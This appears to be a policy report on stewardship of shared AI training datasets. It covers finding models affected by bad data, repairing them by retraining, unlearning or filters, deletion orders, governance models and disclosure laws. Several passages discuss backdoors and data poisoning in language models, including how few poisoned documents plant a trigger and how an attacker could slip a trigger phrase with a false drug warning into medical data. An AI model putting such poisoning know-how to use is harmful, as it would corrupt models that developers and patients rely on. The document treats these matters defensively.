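A steward can look for derived datasets by reading what their makers wrote about them. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do this for 83 popular fine-tuning datasets, drawing on papers, documentation and blogs, and traced them to a network of 430 datasets. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained about 38% of the questions in a mathematics test, although Caco-1.3M's developers hadn't directly included the test. The questions had come in through other datasets, and poisoned examples could spread the same way.

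Comparing the contents of datasets can reveal undocumented links between them. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports that, of 564,885 medical scans from public datasets, 64,888 had at least one duplicate. The researchers found more than 62,000 of the matching pairs only after adapting their software to particular datasets or tracing overlaps by hand. Translations and rewritten text would probably be similarly hard to detect.

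A bad item may also be in datasets that weren't derived from the affected one. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that CommonPool, another image collection, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both came from Common Crawl. A steward who finds a poisoned page should therefore warn others who use the same crawl.

The best way to find models affected by bad data may be through the base models they were built on. Few developers on Hugging Face list their training data, but Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of models there name their base model. Once a steward knows that a base model is affected, it can find many of the models fine-tuned from it.

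### Four ways to repair a trained model

Retraining from a clean version is the most reliable remedy, because the new model never sees the bad data. Its cost depends on the size of the model and the dataset. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token, so for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on as much text as Olmo 3:

6 × 7 billion × 5.9 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ calculations

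This would take about 172,000 chip-hours and cost about $340,000 on chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second and rent for $2 an hour. A company that trained its model on 50,000 chips for two months would need 72 million chip-hours to retrain it, or about $144 million at the same price. It would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

Developers usually save copies of a model during training and may be able to restart from one of them. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the model will on average see the first after only 0.4% of its training, so restarting from a copy that saw none of them would mean repeating nearly all the training. Since 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer might risk restarting from a copy saved 40% of the way through, when the model would have seen about 100. If the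 fault is in a fine-tuning dataset, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation.

Continued training on clean data also costs much less than retraining from scratch, but its effect on backdoors is uncertain. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps, about 1.2% of the model's full pretraining, and their language-switching backdoor weakened only slowly. The decline was hard to predict. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

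*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless coding examples removed backdoors, even when the examples did nothing to override the trigger. This is evidence against the idea, raised earlier, that later training mostly repairs the behaviours it covers. However, the paper defines a successful attack more strictly than some earlier work, so it may have counted backdoors that still partly worked as removed.

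The evidence is stronger for shifts in values. Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from added text equal to about 0.1% of the pretraining data, and Wang and colleagues needed even less. Developers should still test a repaired model with prompts that resemble the bad training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did.

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without full retraining. A typical method adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted items, while training it on other data to preserve its abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term, describes tests in which the methods were given only known poisoned data to remove. The methods still often failed to remove the behaviour the model had learned from that data.

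Results vary with the attack and the method. In *MUBox* (2025), which tested an image classifier, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy once the number of items to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *DUP* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a method that detects likely poisoned samples from the model's internal activity, then trains a small add-on to remove their effects. This method consistently outperformed other defences across several language models and types of attack.

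Unlearning is also hard to verify. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) re-examined 263 released models and found that some published scores changed after a harmless recalibration, even though accuracy on the deleted data stayed the same. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) proposes comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the data. A developer would need to retrain only a representative set of models, not one for every deletion, but even that may be too expensive for a large model.

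A filter on a model's input or output is the quickest and usually the cheapest remedy. If the steward has identified a trigger, a company can add a filter the same day to block prompts that contain it. Filters for false statements are less reliable. The NYU team's fact-checking method, for example, would have let through about one harmful item in twelve. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without the filter.

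| Remedy | Backdoor | Shift in values | Unlawfully held records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reliable if the new dataset is really clean | Works if the developer can identify the content responsible | The surest way to remove them |
| Continued training | May work, but needs testing with the trigger | Usually the best first choice | Not enough: the model may still reveal them |
| Unlearning | Unreliable, even with a full list of the poison | Poor fit: there is rarely a short list of items to forget | Possible, but hard to prove |
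| Filter | Good stopgap if the trigger is known | Weak: the slant may affect many ordinary answers | Stopgap only: the model still holds them |

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but it doesn't define how to test whether that data still influences a trained model. A developer who relies on unlearning can't be sure that a regulator will accept it.

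For other faults, a developer might block the trigger now and remove the poisoned documents before training its next model, which it was going to pay for anyway. The steward has to warn the developer before that training begins.

### Bans, contracts and deletion orders

A steward can ban people who ignore a withdrawal if it knows who they are. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) reserves the right to revoke access to its image-search dataset and invites the public to report misuse, but it accepts that a determined adversary could ignore the licence. A ban is most effective against someone who needs future releases or a secure platform, and does little to someone who already has the only version they want.

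To bring a contract claim, a steward must identify someone who agreed to the terms and have evidence that they broke them. A developer who got the data from someone else's copy may never have agreed to anything. Whether a dataset's licence covers models trained on it is also unclear. Peng and colleagues found that representatives of two popular software libraries had told users that commercial use of such models was generally fine, but declined to give an official answer. A steward can reduce this uncertainty by explicitly mentioning trained models in the terms. The steward must still enforce those terms, as UK Biobank's hundreds of unconfirmed deletions show.

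Regulators have a stronger sanction, model deletion, which requires a company to delete both the data it wrongly obtained or used and the models it built with that data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) notes that private litigants increasingly ask for it too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used the remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC's order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from personal data the company had collected, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

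Later orders dealt with more ordinary products. In 2021 the FTC told Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The company had 90 days to comply, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The next year, the FTC ordered the company formerly called Weight Watchers to delete algorithms trained on children's data, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Understanding Algorithmic Disgorgement Risks of AI-Based Tools* (2025). CyberScoop describes a similar order against Ring, Amazon's security camera company. Christina Lee observes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the remedy has since spread to cases that don't involve unlawfully collected data.

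These companies had collected or handled the data themselves, so the FTC knew which companies its orders should name. With a shared dataset, the person at fault may be an anonymous commenter, while hundreds of developers have used the data in good faith. If a regulator applied the words "in whole or in part" literally, developers could have to delete an entire model because of one unlawful record among billions. An order that gave developers time to retrain would be fairer, though 90 days may not be enough for a large model. Deletion orders also can't recover weights that the public has already downloaded.

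None of these sanctions works well against an anonymous downloader. The steward may have only a throwaway email address, or no record at all, and the downloader may live in a country whose courts won't help. Even if investigators find a suspicious model, they have to prove that it was trained on the withdrawn data.

Companies that sell products under their own name are easier to hold to account. Luccioni and colleagues point out that if a company publicly promises to follow their withdrawal framework, the FTC and state attorneys general can generally enforce that promise under laws against deceptive practices. A dated public notice from the steward would help these enforcers, because a company that kept using the data would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

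## Who should run a shared dataset, and how open it should be

To recall a faulty dataset, a steward needs staff, a list of users and someone with the authority to act quickly. Whether it has them depends largely on what kind of organisation it is and who funds it.

### Volunteers and non-profits

Volunteers can build a large dataset cheaply, but they may not stay to maintain it. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) describes BigScience, a one-year collaboration of more than 1,000 experts that produced a 1.6-terabyte text collection in dozens of languages and a language model called BLOOM. The collection's coverage depended on who joined, so languages that few members spoke got less attention. Once the members of such a project return to their jobs, there may be nobody left to receive reports of poisoned pages.

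A non-profit can last much longer. Common Crawl, for example, has published web archives since 2007. Its director, Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that one family foundation paid for nearly everything for more than fifteen years. He adds that AI companies' donations cover a small fraction of its needs, and that no donor controls what it collects, publishes or removes.

The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, gives a different account based on Common Crawl's tax filings. It found that over 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from donors tied to leading AI companies or data brokers, according to PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor*. Both accounts could be accurate if donations paid for only part of that year's work. Neither shows that a donor influenced a decision, but a steward that depends on AI companies for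 funding may hesitate to publish a warning that embarrasses one of them.

Common Crawl also has trouble correcting its archive. Skrenta says it can't edit an archive file after publication without breaking the file's integrity, so it leaves unwanted pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove New York Times articles, and that The Atlantic later found they were still available. Publishers' lawyers are looking into whether Common Crawl's statements about removals were misleading. Skrenta denies that they were. Whoever is right, anyone who downloads the old files still gets any poisoned pages in them.

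### A public data trust

In a trust, trustees manage something for other people and generally have a legal duty to act in their interests. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national trust that would collect web text and other training data on the public's behalf and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trustees would represent a range of social groups and report regularly to the legislature. Some of the revenue could support the people whose work the models learn from, much as a Canadian levy on blank recording media supports musicians.

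Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies or governments could capture the trust. Companies might lobby or corrupt the trustees. A government that funded the trust could pressure it to approve a project for the intelligence services or to remove politically inconvenient facts from the data. The proposed safeguards are strict conflict-of-interest rules, outside reviews, independence like a central bank's, and funding from the royalties. Royalty funding would make the trust less dependent on ministers but more dependent on AI companies' sales.

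The trust would also have to check that developers who promised to use only its data had done so. One method is to plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data, then test whether the finished model responds to those inputs with the planted answers. This is data poisoning for a benign purpose, so a developer with good defences against poisoning might unintentionally erase the evidence.

In another method, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and the trust reruns a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. For the $144 million training run in the earlier example, rerunning 1% would cost about $1.4 million. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no known way of choosing the stretches is guaranteed to catch cheating.

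The trust's bargaining power is the weakest part of the plan. Anyone can already download trillions of tokens from FineWeb, so few companies would pay a royalty for similar text unless a law made them. Chan and colleagues consider such a law, along with a voluntary label like the one for Fair Trade coffee. They also want the trust to look for poisoned data when it curates its collection, but a trust that scraped the web would collect the same planted comments as everyone else.

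### Communities and public bodies

In a community-governed commons, an institution handles access, money and enforcement, while the people who contribute the data or have a stake in it share in the decisions. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit, collects donated voice recordings for language technology and wrote its own licence to keep control with the community. On Wikipedia, which is far larger, volunteers write the articles and most of the rules, and the Wikimedia Foundation handles the administration. The foundation also sells large companies a faster, more convenient feed of the content, so heavy users help fund a resource that remains free to everyone else.

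Shared datasets differ in how they could resist poisoning. A small language community may know many of its contributors. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, so it depends on volunteers to undo malicious edits before someone copies the site. A web crawl has neither protection, and it's hard to say who its community would be, since it includes text from millions of websites.

Governments and national libraries also publish training data. The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists the National Library of Scotland's digital collections and an Indian hub of language datasets that includes crowdsourced material. A library that scans its own books has firm control over what its dataset includes, but a public body that invites contributions has to check them, as any other steward would.

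| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project | The organisers | Members give time, and sponsors give computing power | Whoever is still involved |
| Non-profit crawl or library | Managers and a board | Donors or member institutions | The board, and the courts if someone sues |
| Data trust (proposed) | Trustees | Developers, through royalties | The trustees, to the legislature |
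| Community-governed commons | The community and its institution | Donors, grants and sometimes large users | The institution, to its community |
| Public repository | Officials or an appointed committee | Mostly taxpayers | The public body, to the government or legislature |

### The US health department's prototype

The most detailed recent plan for a public repository is *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (July 2026), which Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues wrote for the US health department's planning office. It is a proposal and doesn't represent the department's official position. The repository would hold datasets made from patsients' records with identifying details removed, mainly for training AI tools that read medical text. The framework doesn't include a host or a source of funding.

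Four groups would run the repository:

- A governance committee sets the rules and may review requests for sensitive data. Its members include AI researchers, clinicians, and patients or other data contributors.
- Data stewards check each dataset's quality, documentation and privacy protection before it goes in, and review whether users are following the rules. These are staff members, so the term is narrower here than a steward responsible for the whole collection.
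- Data custodians run the computers, manage access and look after security.
- Support staff help users, including those with few resources.

The committee would sort the datasets into two tiers. Anyone could use the low-risk data in Tier 1. Tier 2 would hold data that is more likely to identify someone or cause harm, such as records about rare diseases, or notes whose wording is typical of one hospital. To use Tier 2 data, users would sign a data use agreement that states their purpose, limits sharing, assigns liability, and sets how long they may keep the data. They would also have to report any privacy problem they noticed. Frequent users could sign one master agreement and amend it for each new dataset.

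The repository would audit its own governance at least once a year. Reviewers would check the rules against current law, then go through access logs, violations, appeals and users' comments, and publish the results. The committee would also publish its decisions and a log of changes to the datasets.

Much of this would have helped UK Biobank, especially the public reporting and the regular review of access logs. But the framework leaves the hardest questions to the committee, including who may download Tier 2 data and how to enforce the limits afterwards. It doesn't describe an output check. An annual audit is too slow to stop someone who exports records in an afternoon, so the custodians would need to monitor access continuously.

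The framework focuses mainly on privacy and never mentions poisoning, but some of its measures would help against it. The repository can identify the institutions that contribute data, data stewards inspect datasets before release, and each dataset has a version history. If a poisoned dataset got in, the repository's records would show who had sent it and when.

The inspection could easily miss the poisoned text, though. The framework's examples of quality checks are whether software has split the text into tokens correctly and whether annotators have labelled it consistently. Suppose a patient puts a trigger phrase and a false drug warning into dozens of messages to a clinic, and the clinic contributes its messages to the repository. The software would split the text correctly, the labels could be consistent, and removing names would leave the warning in place.

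The committee could close part of this gap with little effort by adding suspected tampering to the problems that users must report, and by asking contributors which parts of their data came from patients or other outsiders. Tier 1 users sign no agreement, so the repository would have to ask them at registration to report suspected tampering.

### The case for openness

Tarkowski presents open-source AI as a way to reduce the concentration of power in the industry, provided that its developers can get good data. Another argument for openness is safety, because outsiders can find faults in an open dataset, as they did when they discovered illegal images in LAION-5B. Researchers were also able to measure state propaganda in CulturaX and FineWeb because those datasets are open. They couldn't have done so with a company's private training set.

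Openness lets outsiders inspect a dataset, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. NudeNet was available for about six years before the Canadian child-protection centre reported abuse images in it. People who read random samples are as unlikely to find a backdoor as the steward's own reviewers, though outsiders can search the data after a model behaves strangely.

An open dataset also helps attackers, who can download each release and search it for their own text to find out what got past the filters. But keeping the dataset private wouldn't stop them from planting text on the web, and only the owner could look for it. Letting outsiders inspect the data seems better than keeping it secret, at least for web text that attackers can reach anyway.

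The argument about small developers is strong, but openness doesn't put them on an equal footing with large ones. Tarkowski and Warso call this the "Paradox of Open": free resources can challenge powerful companies but also strengthen them, because those companies have the most computing power and can profit most from free data. A student can download FineWeb but can't afford to train a leading model on all of it. The student can still study it, train a small model on it or criticise its contents, none of which would be possible if access required a company contract.

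Restrictions can make the imbalance worse. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, have opted out of Common Crawl's archive. Publishers understandably want to control their work, but a university group that relies on Common Crawl probably can't negotiate a licence with each of them, as a large AI company can.

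How much a restriction entrenches large firms depends on its design. A flat fee of $1 million would shut out most small developers, whereas a fee set as a share of revenue would cost nothing for a developer with no revenue. Chan and colleagues designed their proposed data trust mainly for commercial developers and accept that it couldn't keep track of small teams.

### The case for control

The best argument for controlling access to a dataset is that nobody can undo a release. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore list licences and background checks among the ways to protect dangerous datasets. The argument is convincing for patients' records and for the virus data in the higher biosecurity levels, where one leaked copy can do lasting harm. It is much weaker for ordinary web pages, because a refused applicant can collect the same pages from the web.

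Anonymous access also prevents the steward from warning or punishing users. Common Crawl (2025) acknowledged that many of its downstream users didn't know about the legal opt-out requests it had received, so it published the full list. It could also publish a list of poisoned addresses so that developers could remove those pages from their own copies, but they would first have to know that the list existed.

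If the steward asked for an email address, as gated datasets do, it could warn most direct users, though it still couldn't do much to punish them. Some critics may have good reasons not to give their names, for instance if they are studying their own government's propaganda. The steward could let them use an address that doesn't identify them, since it only needs to reach them.

Even advocates of openness accept some control. Ai2 calls access control based on research needs "essential". Tarkowski and Warso want stewards to share as much as possible while keeping the restrictions each dataset needs. Their 2024 example of restricted sharing was UK Biobank, which shows that a sensible access model is little evidence that the steward enforces it.

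### Open reading with controlled writing

The dispute over openness is mostly about who can read a dataset, while poisoning depends on who can write to it. A steward could therefore let anyone download the data but be strict about additions:

1. Contributors register and sign what they submit.
2. Each submission waits in quarantine while software screens it.
3. Someone other than the contributor approves it.
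4. The steward logs the change and publishes a new version with a new hash.

Tier 1 of the health department's prototype comes close to this, with open reading and checks on what institutions contribute. Doing the same for web text is harder, because the people who write it don't know they are contributing. The steward could approve websites instead of people, and leave out comment sections and other places where strangers can post.

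Ryan and colleagues give no cost figures, though they advise the host to consider recording what governance costs. Reviewing the whole web for approval would be impractical. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covered 33.1 million domains, and at five minutes each, a rough estimate is that one person would need 1,400 years of full-time work to review them all. Reviewing 100,000 domains would take one person about four years, or a team of eight about six months.

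The data left out may be a bigger problem than the staff time. A list of 100,000 approved sites would leave out most of the web, including personal blogs and village newspapers that no reviewer had heard of. The dataset could lose much of its text in small languages. The health department's prototype could have a similar effect, because contributors must document patients' consent and assess statistically how easily someone could identify a patient. A university hospital can probably do this, but a small rural clinic may not be able to, and the data would then represent its patients less well.

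Reviewers would also gain power, because they would decide whether a partisan magazine or a state broadcaster belongs on the list. The steward would therefore need to publish its reasons and offer an appeal process. It would also need to recheck approved sites regularly, since a trusted site can change owners or add a comment section soon after approval. A dishonest employee, or someone with a borrowed login, could still get poisoned data into the dataset.

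A steward could reduce the loss by publishing a reviewed core separately from a much larger unreviewed remainder. Developers of medical or security tools might accept a smaller dataset in return for better control. But anyone who combines the two parts is exposed to whatever is in the remainder, since diluting a few hundred poisoned documents with clean text may not make them harmless. The core would be most useful to developers who train on it alone or want cleaner data for fine-tuning.

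### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and, for text they scraped themselves, list the domains that supplied the most.

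The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must document where the data came from and how they prepared it. The Act explicitly covers data poisoning, requiring developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data.

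Those rules don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, so the training summaries are still compulsory.

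California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) explains that the law covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system available to Californians, even free of charge, if the system came out in 2022 or later. These developers must publish a summary that includes the sources of the data, whether they cleaned or modified it, and when they collected it. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists the exemptions, including any system used only for security and any defence system available only to federal bodies.

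The summary has to be "high-level", but Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law doesn't define the term and provides no compliance mechanism. A developer could try to comply with a few vague sentences.

The law may not survive in its present form, because Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it in court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

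The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure, arguing that large companies otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems. But legally forcing a company to publish something also raises free speech questions, and Lawfare expects the decision in the case to affect how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

### What a summary reveals about poisoning

Suppose a steward discovers that someone planted comments on hundreds of sites in March. The European summaries could help it find developers who used the dataset, even if they never registered, without waiting for journalists to identify them. California's collection dates could rule out a model whose developer stopped collecting data in January.

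The summaries wouldn't show whether a model learned from the poisoned pages. Neither law requires a list of individual documents, and a developer may have filtered out the pages or used a different version of the dataset. A statement that a developer "cleaned" its data could mean that it only removed duplicates. Developers don't have to say whether they tested for backdoors or found any. A list of heavily used domains could help an attacker choose where to post, although most likely sites are easy to guess.

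A confidential report could contain much more. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the largest developers, and companies that sell data, disclose their complete datasets to a government auditor. If a steward supplied a list of poisoned documents, the auditor could search each dataset for them and warn the affected developers without publishing anyone's trade secrets. The auditor would need strong security, because its collection of datasets would be very valuable to a thief.

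### Do stewards have any duties of their own?

Both disclosure laws apply to developers of models and AI systems, so someone who only publishes a dataset generally has nothing to disclose under them. An organisation that publishes a dataset and also develops models, as the Allen Institute does with Dolma 3 and Olmo 3, can have duties as a developer.

Other laws apply to stewards, but they mostly concern whether the content is lawful. A steward in Europe that holds personal data has duties under data protection law, copyright owners can demand removals, and possessing child abuse images is a crime in many countries. These laws don't help much against a backdoor, because a page of gibberish with an odd trigger phrase is usually legal to publish. The EU's Data Governance Act, which Tarkowski and Warso mention, regulates intermediaries that arrange data sharing between others, so it would generally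 not cover a website that simply offers a file for download.

Hausenloy and colleagues would require companies that sell data to verify their customers' identities for certain datasets and report them to the government. This is reasonable for a company that sells hazardous data. Extending the rule to every free dataset would end anonymous downloading, and many volunteers would probably stop publishing rather than take on the paperwork. A lighter duty to keep a working contact address, preserve version records and post warnings about known faults would be far easier for a small steward to meet, but someone would still have to carry it out after a volunteer project ended.
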